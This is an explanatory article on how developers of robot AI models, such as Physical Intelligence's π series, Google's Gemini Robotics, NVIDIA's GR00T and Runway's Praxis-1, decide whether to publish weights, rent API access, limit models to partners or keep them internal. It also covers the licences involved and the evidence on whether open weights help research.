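# How developers of robot AI models decide whether to publish, sell or withhold them

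## What is an embodied AI model, and how can one be released?

An embodied AI model is an AI model that perceives, plans or acts through a physical machine, such as a robot arm or a humanoid. Most current ones are built from large language models. A developer takes a model already trained on text and images from the web and trains it further on recordings of robots at work, until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into a movement. The developer then decides who else may use it. It can post the model for anyone to download, charge for access to it over the internet, give access to a few partners, sell it only inside finished robots, or keep it in the laboratory. Developers of text models have faced much the same choice since 2019, and most of the terms for these options come from them.

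### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone tells a two-armed kitchen robot to put the cup on the shelf. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system in enough detail to trace how it would handle such an instruction from start to finish. The paper comes from Physical Intelligence, a US start-up whose models run on many kinds of robot.

The process starts with images from up to four cameras (one in front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear), including frames from the last few seconds. Sensors in the joints also supply a list of numbers giving the position of the arms.

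A planner takes the instruction and the camera images and outputs only text describing the next small step, such as "pick up the cup" or, later, "place the cup on the shelf". In π0.7, the planner is a model with the same design as the main one, but a person can also take over and coach the robot one sentence at a time. Because "pick up the cup" doesn't specify details such as whether the gripper should take the rim or the handle, the system can add an image generator, which draws what the cameras should soon see if the step goes well. It draws a new image whenever the step changes, and otherwise every four seconds.

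The next model takes the camera pictures, the joint positions, the written step and the drawn goal, and outputs motion commands in chunks of 50. Each command sets target positions for the joints, or for the gripper, at one instant. Most of the company's robots run at 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new chunk computed from newer pictures. If the cup slips, the commands can change within about a second.

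The lowest layer is a controller, which is ordinary control software. For each joint, it measures the gap between the target and actual positions and sends the motor a signal proportional to that gap, with a damping term that depends on speed. Engineers call this proportional-derivative (PD) control. If a command specifies where the gripper should go, another calculation first converts that position into joint angles.

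The names of the model types follow this division of labour. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. An embodied reasoning model interprets the scene and plans steps in text, and leaves the movement to another model or controller. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes this arrangement at Google DeepMind, where the planner gives the VLA each step in plain language and can look up information, such as local recycling rules before the robot sorts rubbish. The model card for the current planner, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and only text as output.

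The division of work between planner and VLA has changed before. In early 2023, Google's large model PaLM-E wrote commands such as "move the blue block to the left", and a smaller model on the robot turned them into motion. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a Google team then dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to produce the motion itself. The new model, RT-2, output a string of eight numbers for each camera image, seven of which set the gripper's position, rotation and opening. Google coined the term VLA to describe it. Even the smallest version produced only about five commands a second, when about 50 would have been ideal, and the arm jerked. Later models output commands in chunks of 50 to address this.

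A newer type, the world action model, builds on a video model and predicts future video and robot actions together, whereas a VLA builds on a model of images and text. According to NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs*, the advantage is that a model trained to predict how scenes unfold has already learned some physics. Runway, which also makes video models, announced a world action model in *Praxis-1 is now available*. The two types overlap slightly, since the VLA π0.7 also uses generated images of the future, but a separate model generates those images and only the VLA produces the actions.

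An embodiment is a particular robot body, with its joints, sensors, hands and controls. An on-device model runs on the robot's own computer and needs no remote server.

### What a developer can hand over

Because the planner and the VLA are separate models, a developer can release one and withhold the other. Google offers its planner to developers generally but its VLAs only to early-access partners (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Each model also has parts that can be released separately, and what a recipient can do depends heavily on which parts they get.

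A paper lets outsiders copy the method if they have their own data, robots and computing power. The developer can publish a correction but cannot make readers forget what they have learned. A demonstration video gives outsiders less, because it shows only that the robot did the task at least once, in a clip the developer chose. Solaiman (2023) warns in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that cherry-picked demonstrations of closed systems give little insight into what those systems can do in general.

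Still, outsiders can check some claims using only a paper and a video. Physical Intelligence reported that π0.7, with step-by-step coaching, had loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, and offered this as a sign that the model recombines skills in new ways. Its team had found only two episodes in the training data of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some footage from DROID, a public set of robot recordings. The Decoder examined the DROID footage in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. In that footage, a robot arm opens an air-fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is close to the supposedly new task, though the company calls the episodes "quite different". Public material was enough to raise the doubt, but settling it would require running the model, and probably retraining it without those episodes.

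Running an embodied AI model requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and keep a copy. A model has open weights when anyone may download them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The developer can later release a better version or take down the download page, but it cannot recall copies or see what people do with them. Solaiman notes that users can also disable the safety controls.

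Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a new task or robot. Developers can release the code for this separately from the model's weights. When Physical Intelligence (2025) released an earlier model, π0, it listed the base weights, several fine-tuned versions, example code for running the model and code for fine-tuning it. Someone with only the weights could run the model but would have to write their own code to fine-tune it. Anyone who has copied published code or weights keeps the copy.

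Training data is the component that takes the most labour to produce. For RT-2, people steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months, according to Understanding AI. A recipient of such recordings can train a different model on them, or check what an existing model was trained on, as in the air-fryer case. DROID is a dataset released on its own. It contains more than 50,000 demonstrations, all on one make of robot arm, according to NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*. Here too, the developer can change only its own copy after release.

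With API access, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers. The customer's robot sends pictures and an instruction to those servers and receives commands. Some services also let customers fine-tune the model. Under the scheme in Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload their recordings and the company trains the model on its own computers. The developer can monitor and limit traffic, replace the underlying model or cut a customer off.

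Someone who buys a finished robot gets the model's behaviour but not the model as a separate product. Figure, a humanoid maker, has so far talked only of selling hardware and software together, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*, so another manufacturer cannot put Figure's software in its own machines. The maker also decides how much a buyer can change. The same article describes a journalist who bought the cheap version of a robot dog from the Chinese firm Unitree and could only use the supplied controller. Versions that owners can program cost three to four times as much. The maker can keep changing the software as long as the robot accepts its updates. If the model runs on the robot itself, however, a copy of the weights is kept on the customer's premises, where even a developer that makes its own hardware finds the copy difficult to secure.

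### From internal use to full publication

The debate about such choices began with language models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. It feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) in May, then one with 774 million, and finally the full model with 1.5 billion, nine months after the first. In a staged release like this one, the developer widens access in steps, with time between them to observe use and fix faults. OpenAI released the larger models partly because it had found minimal evidence of misuse. The same evidence would be expected whether the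 caution had worked or the model had never posed much danger, so the episode did not settle whether staged release is worth the effort.

The method also depends on keeping the later stages secret. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service and planned to release the weights afterwards. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later.

Before Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), discussion had mostly concerned what information to disseminate, including papers, code and models. Shevlane also treated a model as a tool, and proposed that developers let people use it under controlled conditions without handing over the software. He argued that this works best through the cloud, where a developer can restrict use and prevent unauthorised changes to the system. A developer can hardly do either with software on a user's own computer.

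Solaiman then put the options on one scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (users get a simple interface on the developer's servers), API, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also releases all the other components, including training data. When a model is fully closed, people outside the company may not know it exists. More open releases make it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system and leave power less concentrated in the few firms able to build one, but they give the developer less control over misuse.

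The scale was based on text, image and similar systems from 2018 to 2022, and it needs some adjustment for robots. It has no level for a finished robot, which gives an outsider a copy of the model but tries to keep it locked inside the machine. Staged release is also an awkward level, because it is a schedule for moving through the others. Solaiman's separate distinction between gated and public access is more useful, because a developer can choose its users without hosting the model for them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a VLA for local devices that is available only to trusted testers, which are outside organisations that the developer picks for early, restricted access. The model works without a network, so some form of its weights has to be on the tester's machine. Solaiman considers gates on downloadable systems unreliable, because the developer cannot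 fully monitor whether recipients pass the files on, though the gates still create a barrier.

Commercial licences can offer an option between API access and open weights. Runway sells licences that let customers run its models, including a world action model, on their own computers. A contract is then the main restraint on the customer. The most open releases in robotics are more often research projects than products. OpenWAM's *pretrain_robot_only*, a downloadable world action model, comes with a statement that it was trained on 600 hours of robot recordings from a named dataset. This is close to full openness, but a complete release would also include all the code and data needed to repeat the training.

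### Where robots differ from chatbots

Unlike a chatbot, which works for a new user straight away, a VLA usually does not work on a new robot, because it learns from commands recorded on particular robot bodies. Training raises the probability that the model gives to those commands, given the pictures and instruction that went with them. Ai and colleagues give the example of the UR5e, an industrial arm much longer and heavier than the arms behind most of their data. In their set-up, it stands at the sides of the table, has a different gripper and takes 20 commands a second. It has to handle objects by a different strategy, so commands that suit a light arm would send it to the wrong place. Fine-tuning adapts the model to the new robot. Physical Intelligence found 1 to 20 hours of recordings sufficient for a variety of tasks with π0, but warned that the model "may or may not work for you"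 on other robots. Parada reports that Google's current on-device model typically adapts to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

The need for fine-tuning may be shrinking. The Decoder reports that π0.7 folded T-shirts on the UR5e with an 80 percent success rate, although its developer had no recordings of that robot folding anything. This is a narrower claim than success on a robot new to the model, because only the task was new to the robot. A start-up called Dream Labs sells API access without fine-tuning, but according to Understanding Robots this works only for fixed robots with two arms. For most other robots, weights are of limited use without the means to fine-tune them, and so is an API that cannot take in the customer's own recordings.

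Someone who downloads a language model needs a computer, but someone who downloads a VLA also needs a robot with suitable cameras and a processor fast enough to keep up. Hardware also complicates the choice between renting out access to a model and handing over a copy. Understanding Robots points out that half a second of network delay could cause a serious accident, and one company, Sunday Robotics, moved its model from cloud servers onto its humanoid because home Wi-Fi was too erratic. Most of Physical Intelligence's early API projects did run through the cloud, though some had connection trouble. Cloud hosting gives the developer the most control but sometimes doesn't suit the robot, while a local copy on another company's machine is easier to steal.

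Finally, a robot model's bad commands may knock the cup off the shelf before anyone can check them, whereas a person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it. Some safeguards are therefore outside the VLA. In the Google systems that Parada describes, separate software on the robot handles collision avoidance, and the newest planner can bring the robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close. Downloaded VLA weights include neither safeguard, so whoever builds the robot has to supply both. Hosting also carries risks, because replacing a model on the developer's servers changes how robots already at work will move, and withdrawing it may stop them.

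The table runs from the most closed option to the most open.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still change or withdraw | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only | Read or watch whatever the developer publishes | Everything except what it has published | None confirmed; outsiders may not know of the model |
| Finished robot | Use the robot within the maker's limits | The software, while the robot accepts updates | Figure's humanoids |
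| Trusted testers | Try the model under agreed terms | Who takes part; copies on testers' machines are harder to control | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 |
| API access | Send requests and build products on the replies | The model, the limits on use and each customer's access | Gemini Robotics ER 2 |
| Private licence | Run the model on their own computers under contract | Future versions and the contract | Runway's licensed world action model |
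| Open weights | Run, fine-tune and copy the model | Future versions only | Praxis-1 |
| Fully open | Also inspect the data and repeat the training | Future versions only | OpenWAM's robot-only model (a near case) |

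## Why do some developers publish the weights?

Companies that publish the weights of a robot model usually hope to earn money from a related product or service, such as chips, robots, paid support or a later model. They tend not to publish the recordings they trained it on. In public, they talk mainly about helping research. Researchers do use the published models, but the figures so far show how many people try them, not how much the models speed up research.

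### Five releases

Physical Intelligence published the code and weights for π0 as openpi on 4 February 2025, a few months after announcing the model. The company called the release an experiment. It had built π0 for its own robots, which differ from widely used ones such as ALOHA, a cheap two-armed robot, and the single-arm set-up behind the DROID dataset. From its own experiments, it estimated that fine-tuning would take 1 to 20 hours of recordings. It also included versions already fine-tuned for those two robots, for tasks such as folding towels and scooping food, to give newcomers something that might run immediately. Collaborators at the University of Montreal, the University of Washington, KAIST in South Korea and other places ran openpi on DROID robots in rooms that were not in the training data.

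Physical Intelligence left its own robot recordings out of the February release. According to *openpi*, the base models learned from more than 10,000 hours of robot data. For π0, that data combined a public collection with recordings from seven types of the company's own robots. In June 2025 the company added instructions for training a VLA on the full DROID dataset, which roughly reproduce how it made one of its fine-tuned models. Outsiders can therefore repeat that fine-tuning, but not the training of the base models.

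When Physical Intelligence published π0.5 in September 2025, it also held back parts of the model. openpi supports only the component that outputs continuous movement. The missing parts include the component that predicts the next subtask and the work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the page for a converted copy in Hugging Face's open robotics toolkit. Outsiders therefore have to supply the step-by-step planning themselves.

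Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists openpi's licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the work if they keep the required notices. The terms for π0.5 are less clear. The converted copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, came with a statement that it follows openpi's licence. A later edit, Hugging Face's *add license and language tag*, kept that statement but labelled the weights with the licence for Gemma, Google's family of open models, presumably because Physical Intelligence had built π0.5 from one of them. A firm that wants to sell a product built on π0.5 would need to check both licences.

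Runway promised an open release when it announced Praxis-1 in September 2026. Before the public release, three partners ran the model on their own hardware: Noble Machines on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on a six-jointed industrial arm and Ultra on a two-armed warehouse robot. On 11 November, Runway posted the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning them, all under the Apache 2.0 licence, which Runway says allows commercial use. The release does not include the video used to train the model.

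Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and cars, released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 5 August 2026. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the release covers everything from post-training on real robots to deployment, plus code for benchmark tests. The article does not name a licence. Xiaomi trained the model in two stages. In the first, described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), the model learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot, in which people handled objects with hand-held grippers while cameras filmed from their point of view. In the second, called post-training, it used about 10,000 hours of recordings, mostly from Xiaomi's own robots, to learn to control robot bodies and follow ordinary instructions. The paper's abstract promises code and model weights but does not mention the recordings. In May, before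 the release, Xiaomi had no public datasets on its Hugging Face page.

Perceptron, a start-up whose founders came from Meta, published more of its code than most developers. Its model Isaac 0.5 can control a robot and answer questions about a video. Perceptron supplies the weights, a technical report, and code for training the model on robot actions, fine-tuning it, running it and evaluating it. It describes the training data, which covers 100,000 hours of robot experience from more than 35 robot systems and a million hours of general video, but does not list the recordings among what it provides. Perceptron's page for the model gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which is more permissive than the licence for its first model, Isaac 0.1. Perceptron also described that model as open-source, but released it under a Creative Commons licence that rules out commercial use.

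NVIDIA seems to have restricted the licence for its GR00T models, which are VLAs for humanoids, because of the training data. In 2025 the code was under Apache 2.0, but NVIDIA allowed only research use of the weights. A user called park10 asked on the company's forum, in *Clarification on GR00T License for Commercial Use*, whether industrial robots could run the models. The answer was that this was "a data issue, not a license choice", because some of the pre-training data came with licences that ruled out such use.

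The next version, N1.7, came out in early access in April 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports training it on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people at work, whereas the previous version was trained on a few thousand hours of recordings from remote-controlled robots. NVIDIA announced in *EARLY ACCESS* that the licence now permits production use. It does not link the two changes, but the new data would explain why the licence changed.

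Users of N1.7 still have to check which licence applies. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, hrayo712 pointed out that the code's page seemed to put the whole release under Apache 2.0, while the model card named the NVIDIA Open Model License. Under that licence, NVIDIA (2025) allows commercial use and the distribution of altered versions. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026), a variant from July, has a newer agreement. In it, NVIDIA (2026) grants the same permissions and adds that it claims no ownership of a model's outputs. The differences between these documents are probably small for most robot makers. The change from the 2025 weights to N1.7 is much larger, because nobody could put the earlier weights in a product.

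### Who gains from a free model

NVIDIA has the simplest commercial reason to publish weights. Training an embodied model from scratch costs more than most robotics start-ups can spend. If they can start with a free model, more of them will get as far as building robots, which need the kind of chips NVIDIA sells. NVIDIA lists start-ups that want to cut training costs among the intended users of its July model. It supports N1.7 on its own hardware, from data-centre processors to the Jetson computers that go inside robots.

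NVIDIA also benefits when other companies give models away. openpi requires an NVIDIA processor with at least 8 gigabytes of memory to run a model. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which needs less memory because it trains only a small set of added numbers, takes over 22 gigabytes. Fine-tuning the whole model takes more than 70, which requires a data-centre chip such as the A100, so someone who gets π0.5 for free may still end up renting one. Praxis-1 also runs on NVIDIA hardware without further work.

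NVIDIA has extended the idea to a whole robot. According to IT-Online, each of its reference humanoids combines a Unitree body nearly six feet tall, five-fingered hands from Sharpa, and NVIDIA's own Jetson Thor computer and GR00T software. Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA Reveals Open Humanoid Robot Platform for Academic Research* reports that Unitree is due to sell the robot from late 2026. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, says it will give researchers a single open platform, and he expects humanoids to create a market worth trillions of dollars.

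A standard robot body also makes technical sense, because a VLA usually needs fine-tuning for each new robot. Laboratories with identical robots can exchange weights and recordings with much less of that work. NVIDIA's researchers will use the same design to develop future GR00T models, so they can build on whatever other laboratories publish. They will not automatically see unpublished recordings and logs, because users keep control of them.

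Runway does not sell chips or robots, so it needs another source of income. The free weights can serve as a sample, letting a robot maker test whether Praxis-1 works on its machine before paying someone to make it work better. Runway's announcement invites anyone planning a deployment to contact its robotics team, and the company also sells model licences that include help from the researchers who built the model. Perceptron gives a sales address for companies that want help running Isaac on their own computers, and Physical Intelligence used the openpi announcement to look for partners who wanted customised models. This income depends on adaptation staying difficult, because a robot maker that could fine-tune a model in an afternoon would have little reason to pay for help.

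Physical Intelligence gave the fullest version of the research argument. It said the field would have to work together on the many open questions about building and using such models. It said open language models had led to new applications, research methods and products, and it hoped for the same in robotics, along with larger public datasets. It also asked users to report problems and tell it what they wanted to do, to help guide its own work.

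Physical Intelligence benefits from publishing weights because outsiders can try its models on robots it doesn't own and tasks it hasn't thought of. One outside researcher, Moo Jin Kim, fine-tuned π0 so that an ALOHA robot scooped ingredients for trail mix. Hugging Face converted the model to PyTorch, a popular programming framework, in time for the release, and Physical Intelligence added its own PyTorch support seven months later. Runway's three partners likewise adapted one set of weights to three very different robot bodies. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the paper on its previous model, Xiaomi said only that it was opening the model to help future research. Perceptron's only explanation in its model card is that open models are essential to progress in robotics.

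Developers who publish weights may also hope that their model becomes the base on which everyone else builds. So far, no model has come as close to that position as the file format that LeRobot, the Hugging Face toolkit, uses for robot recordings. openpi trains on recordings in that format, GR00T N1.7 accepts them, and Praxis-1 works with the toolkit directly. NVIDIA has since built GR00T into LeRobot and plans to add its Cosmos world models. A laboratory that stores its recordings in this format can easily try different models. This benefits the laboratory, as well as Hugging Face, which supplies the toolkit, and NVIDIA, which supplies the chips. It does less for the developer of any one model, because users can also switch to another model easily.

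Publishing the weights also gives a newcomer a way to be first at something. Perceptron says that Isaac 0.5 is, to its knowledge, the first open model at the frontier of video understanding, embodied reasoning and robot control. Without the word "open", Perceptron would have to compare Isaac with closed systems that outsiders can't test. The model card compares Isaac with seven other models, including π0.5 and OpenVLA, an early open VLA from academic researchers. Isaac has every feature in the table, but Perceptron chose the features. Runway similarly claims to beat every open-weight VLA on one leaderboard. Such a reputation probably helps with hiring too, though neither company gives that as a reason.

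Runway also argues that American leadership in physical AI will depend on American models becoming more open and easier to combine with different hardware. Runway presumably expects robot makers who build on an American model to go on to use American chips, tools and support.

The concern has some basis. Perceptron built Isaac 0.5 on a model from the Qwen family, and a Stanford group built its world action model, *OpenWAM*, on the video model Wan2.2. Both base models come from Alibaba, a Chinese company. Still, Runway would profit if the American government acted on its argument. Publishing weights also benefits companies outside the United States. A robot maker in Shenzhen can use Praxis-1 on the same terms as one in Texas, and NVIDIA's reference humanoid uses a Chinese robot body.

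A company can pursue several of these aims without publishing a VLA. In September 2026 Intrinsic, a robotics group at Google, released part of its platform as open source (Smith, 2026, *An open source approach to physical AI from Intrinsic*). The package covers real-time control, planning of movements and grasps, simulation, camera calibration and drivers for supported robots, but it does not include a VLA. Users can swap arms, grippers and sensors without rewriting the drivers. If such software makes robots easier to set up, more customers may want the models that Google rents out or shares only with partners.

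### Do open weights speed up research?

The best figures on uptake are for the π models. About a day after the release of openpi, 937 people had bookmarked it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and 57 had made their own copy of the project, according to Ecosyste.ms. Those early counts mostly measure curiosity, so the figures for π0.5, from nearly a year after its release, are more informative. In August 2026 the converted copy on LeRobot's page had 21,342 downloads in a month, and users had published 328 fine-tuned models based on it.

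The download count can overstate use, because one laboratory can download the same file many times and an automated test can do so every night. It also misses anyone who took the weights from Physical Intelligence's own storage. The list of fine-tuned models leaves out those that companies keep private, and some of the models on it may be student exercises. The 328 models show that people outside the company can adapt π0.5, but not how many of them got a robot to do something useful.

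Other open models have been downloaded far less. Isaac 0.5 had 463 downloads in a month. In May 2026 the most popular version of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on Xiaomi's page had 668, and a version for one particular simulated robot had 18. The comparison is rough because the models differ in age, but it suggests that posting weights is only a small part of getting people to use them. π0.5 has about 4 billion parameters and works in the LeRobot toolkit, so a laboratory with one good graphics card can try it. The same laboratory would struggle with Isaac 0.5, which has 36 billion parameters and, according to its model card, does not yet run in the standard version of LeRobot.

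Published weights have made some research possible that closed models would have ruled out or made much harder. To test whether its new model learned tasks faster than existing ones, Xiaomi (2026) fine-tuned it and π0.5, whose weights are public, on the same four tasks (packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading laundry and packing a box). With an average of under 10 hours of demonstrations per task for each model, Xiaomi's succeeded 75 percent of the time and π0.5 succeeded 40 percent. With up to 40 hours per task, the figures rose to 85 and 53 percent, and both models packed the box every time. Xiaomi had an interest in the result and may have tuned its own model more carefully. But anyone can download π0.5 and test how well it learns similar tasks, which a competitor's demonstration video wouldn't allow.

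Developers also build on open models. To study how video prediction helps a robot, the Stanford group started with Wan2.2 instead of training its own video model. It trained Wan2.2 further on more than 10,000 hours of robot video and tried different orders for predicting video and actions. When the model predicted the video first, the group's changes to the training raised success on one set of long simulated tasks from 68.4 to 97.8 percent. Xiaomi started its VLA from a Qwen model and used another Qwen model to write descriptions for its 100,000 hours of recordings. Writing them took about two weeks, and the company says doing it by hand would have been prohibitive.

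This is decent evidence that openness saves work. It is harder to tell whether it speeds up the field as a whole, because we don't know what the same people would have done without the open models. Xiaomi could have trained or bought a model to do the labelling. The case for a real gain is strongest for the Stanford group, which would have had more trouble because few universities can afford to train a large video model. Open video and language models contributed as much to the gain as open VLAs did. These papers mainly use π0.5 as a baseline to outperform.

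### What rivals get

A competitor can download free weights as easily as a university can. NWO Robotics advertises a hosted service based on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, with customer accounts, usage limits and audit logs, and argues that weights alone cannot support this kind of commercial use. Xiaomi sells devices, so such a service may do it little harm. A developer that wants to rent out its own model would be in a worse position, because the Apache 2.0 licence allows another company to host that model and charge less, with no training costs to recover.

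Competitors can also train their own model to imitate the published one, a method known as distillation, or publish tests in which their own model outperforms it. Xiaomi's test of π0.5 was useful research, but it also promoted Xiaomi by making Physical Intelligence look worse.

Neither Physical Intelligence nor Runway answers this objection in its announcement. Physical Intelligence comes closest when it says that some of the hardest problems are still ahead and that the field has to solve them together. If so, a company loses little by sharing an early model, because the market is still small, and it may gain a lot from other people's work. That is a reasonable bet for a start-up with an experimental model. It becomes less attractive once customers are willing to pay, and Physical Intelligence has since begun to rent access to its models through an API.

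Developers who publish weights can still keep their training data, which may protect them from competitors. Xiaomi trained the same model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of about 20,000 hours of recordings, and measured how well each version predicted movements in recordings it had not seen. With the two smaller amounts, the error fell at first and then rose again, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. With the two larger amounts, the error kept falling. Xiaomi then compared models of roughly 3, 5 and 10 billion parameters on the full 20,000 hours, and found that size made less difference than the amount of data had. It concluded that data was the main bottleneck. The Decoder's *xiaomi robotics 1 shows that more data beats bigger models* also highlighted this result. A rival that downloads Xiaomi's weights gets the benefit of 100,000 hours of recordings in this one model,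 but would have to collect its own recordings to train a better model from scratch.

Perceptron's results make that protection look less secure. The company trained Isaac on different mixtures of general video and recordings from remote-controlled robots, then worked out which mixtures led to the same error in predicting robot movements. With 1,000 hours of general video, the model needed about 5,900 hours of robot recordings to reach a given error. With a million hours of video, it needed about 28 to reach the same error. These figures describe predictions on recorded movements, and a robot can still drop the cup after a small error, so they may overstate how far video can replace robot recordings in practice. But Runway similarly reports that ordinary web video works as well as video of remote-controlled robots for the first stage of training. If both companies are right, a private store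 of robot recordings will be worth less, and a large collection of video, with the computers to train on it, will be worth more. Runway's business is video models, so it probably has less to lose by giving Praxis-1 away than a company whose main asset is its robot recordings.

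## Why do others rent access or admit only chosen partners?

Developers who rent out a model, or give it only to partners they choose, want other companies to use it without releasing the weights to everyone. They say openly that they learn from how customers use their models. Outside observers think the risk of competitors copying a model also matters a great deal, but developers say much less about that. The choice is harder than it is for chatbots because the weights are safest on the developer's own server, and a robot can't always wait for a server to reply.

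### Google opens the planner but not the VLAs

On 30 July 2026 Google DeepMind announced three robot models with different access terms. Developers can use the planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through the Gemini API or Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. The planner is still in private preview on Google's platform for large businesses, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026). Only early-access partners can use the main VLA, Gemini Robotics 2. Google DeepMind also limits the on-device VLA to partners, listing its status as "Trusted testers".

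At first Google restricted the planner too. When it announced the first Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it let a few trusted testers such as Boston Dynamics try the planner and worked with the humanoid maker Apptronik on the VLA. In June it added the first on-device version, again for trusted testers. In September 2025 it opened version 1.5 of the planner to developers through the Gemini API but kept the matching VLA for selected partners. The July 2026 release followed the same pattern. In October 2026 Understanding Robots noted that Google was still restricting some robot models after a year and a half.

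Google has explained why it made the on-device model, but not why so few people can use it. Parada says many robots have to work without an internet connection or can't tolerate network delay. She gives no reason for limiting either VLA to partners. Her announcement also covers safety tests, but she doesn't connect them with the access terms.

Safety can't be the whole reason for restricting VLAs more than planners, even though a VLA moves motors and a planner only writes text. Hansen and Xu describe a demonstration in which ER 2 directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack by calling Spot's ordinary functions for walking and moving its arm. Google has published the code, so anyone with a Spot can already let a Google model decide what the robot does, although Spot's own software still controls how it moves.

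The work of adapting a model to each robot probably matters as well. ER 2 can leave the movement to any vision-language-action model (VLA), so Google doesn't have to adapt ER 2 to each robot. VLAs do need adapting, and someone has to collect the examples and find out what went wrong when the arm misses. A team can do that much more easily with a few partners than with thousands of strangers.

The newsletter Understanding Robots argues that companies seen as leaders have strong incentives not to open their models widely, because public access gives competitors a lot of information. It was writing about the US start-ups Physical Intelligence and Generalist, but the argument applies equally to Google. The newsletter also reports that Google DeepMind wants to be the "Android" of robotics. Android runs on phones from many manufacturers, so a permanent list of chosen partners would fit that goal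 poorly. Google may well open the VLAs once they are easier to adapt, as it did with the planner.

### How a robot maker rents a model

Physical Intelligence began taking applications for its rental service, the Pi API, on 13 October 2026. On the application form, it asks companies, among other things, how many hours of remote-control recordings they have for the task they want a robot to do, according to Understanding Robots. For a maker of two-armed canteen robots, that task might be putting cups on shelves.

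Once admitted, the company uploads its recordings and starts a fine-tuning run on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The fine-tuned model stays on those computers and controls the canteen robot over the internet. The company then watches where the robot fails. If the robot keeps knocking over cups with narrow bases, for example, the company records more demonstrations with such cups, uploads them and trains the model again.

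Physical Intelligence says that its early collaborations all followed this cycle, whether the problem was an inside-out garment or an ingredient that fell out of a scoop. It built the API so that customers could run the cycle themselves. One early user, Almond, makes a two-armed robot called Axol and wants to use it to build more Axols. After four days with the API, Almond had a model that removed the rough edges from small spacers used in Axol's assembly. This is good evidence that an outside team can get started quickly, but a video of the robot at work doesn't show how many spacers it drops in a day.

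The service handles training and running the models, which openpi left to the user. People who downloaded the earlier models had to find their own computers for both, as 中村 (2026) points out in *AIの土台を作る企業、現場で育てる企業*. Customers of the API still have to connect the robot, test it on site and deal with its failures. The help is worth more if few people have the skills to do the work themselves. Li Yuan (2026), in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？*, guesses that only about a thousand people in China can make proper use of the tools for this kind of further training. If that is roughly right, most robot makers would still need help even with free weights.

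Generalist opened a waiting list on the same day. It had been admitting partners since April 2026, when it introduced its current model in *GEN-1* and invited companies to apply by e-mail. On the new form, applicants state what kind of robot they have (underwater robots are one option) and whether the model must run locally. Understanding Robots found no mention of fine-tuning on the form but expected customers to need some.

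The way Generalist trains GEN-1 supports that guess. The first stage uses about half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wear while they work, and no robot data. The model therefore has to learn both how to control the robot and how to do the task from roughly an hour of robot recordings. Generalist reports average success of 99 percent on a handful of tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64 percent for its previous model. Generalist chose these tasks, and it admits that other tasks did not reach that level.

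GEN-1, Generalist's model, sometimes improvises, for example by shaking a bag to settle an object inside. Generalist calls such behaviour a strength in some cases and a liability in others, because a robot's actions have physical consequences and users differ on what it should not do. This could also justify slow, selective access, since a few partners could report such surprises before they became common. But Generalist presents it as a reason to improve its control over the model, and does not use it to explain who gets access.

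A developer can also rent out a model without choosing its customers. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announced a public API in October for Dream-1, a world action model, at prices from $3 an hour. Dream Labs had only just announced itself, with $90 million in funding, so it had more to gain from attention than an established company. Customers whose robots have two arms and simple two-fingered grippers can skip fine-tuning. The company also offers fine-tuning, but Li Yuan notes that in its own simulated tests, this made most of the robots, not all, better at following instructions.

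### The weights Physical Intelligence kept

Physical Intelligence gave away the weights of π0 and π0.5 but seems to have published none since. Its API announcement linked to openpi for those two models only. Its partners were using a successor, π0.6, by February 2026. It has also described π\*0.6, which learned further from trial and reward, and π0.7, the model that loaded the sweet potato. In March 2026 it announced a memory system for tasks that last more than ten minutes. Outsiders can read about this work but can use the newer models only through the company.

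The size of π0.7 does not explain why Physical Intelligence is withholding it. Perceptron has published the weights of Isaac 0.5, which is about seven times as large. According to The Decoder, Physical Intelligence built π0.7 from a four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which Google released openly, and an 860-million-parameter part that produces the movements.

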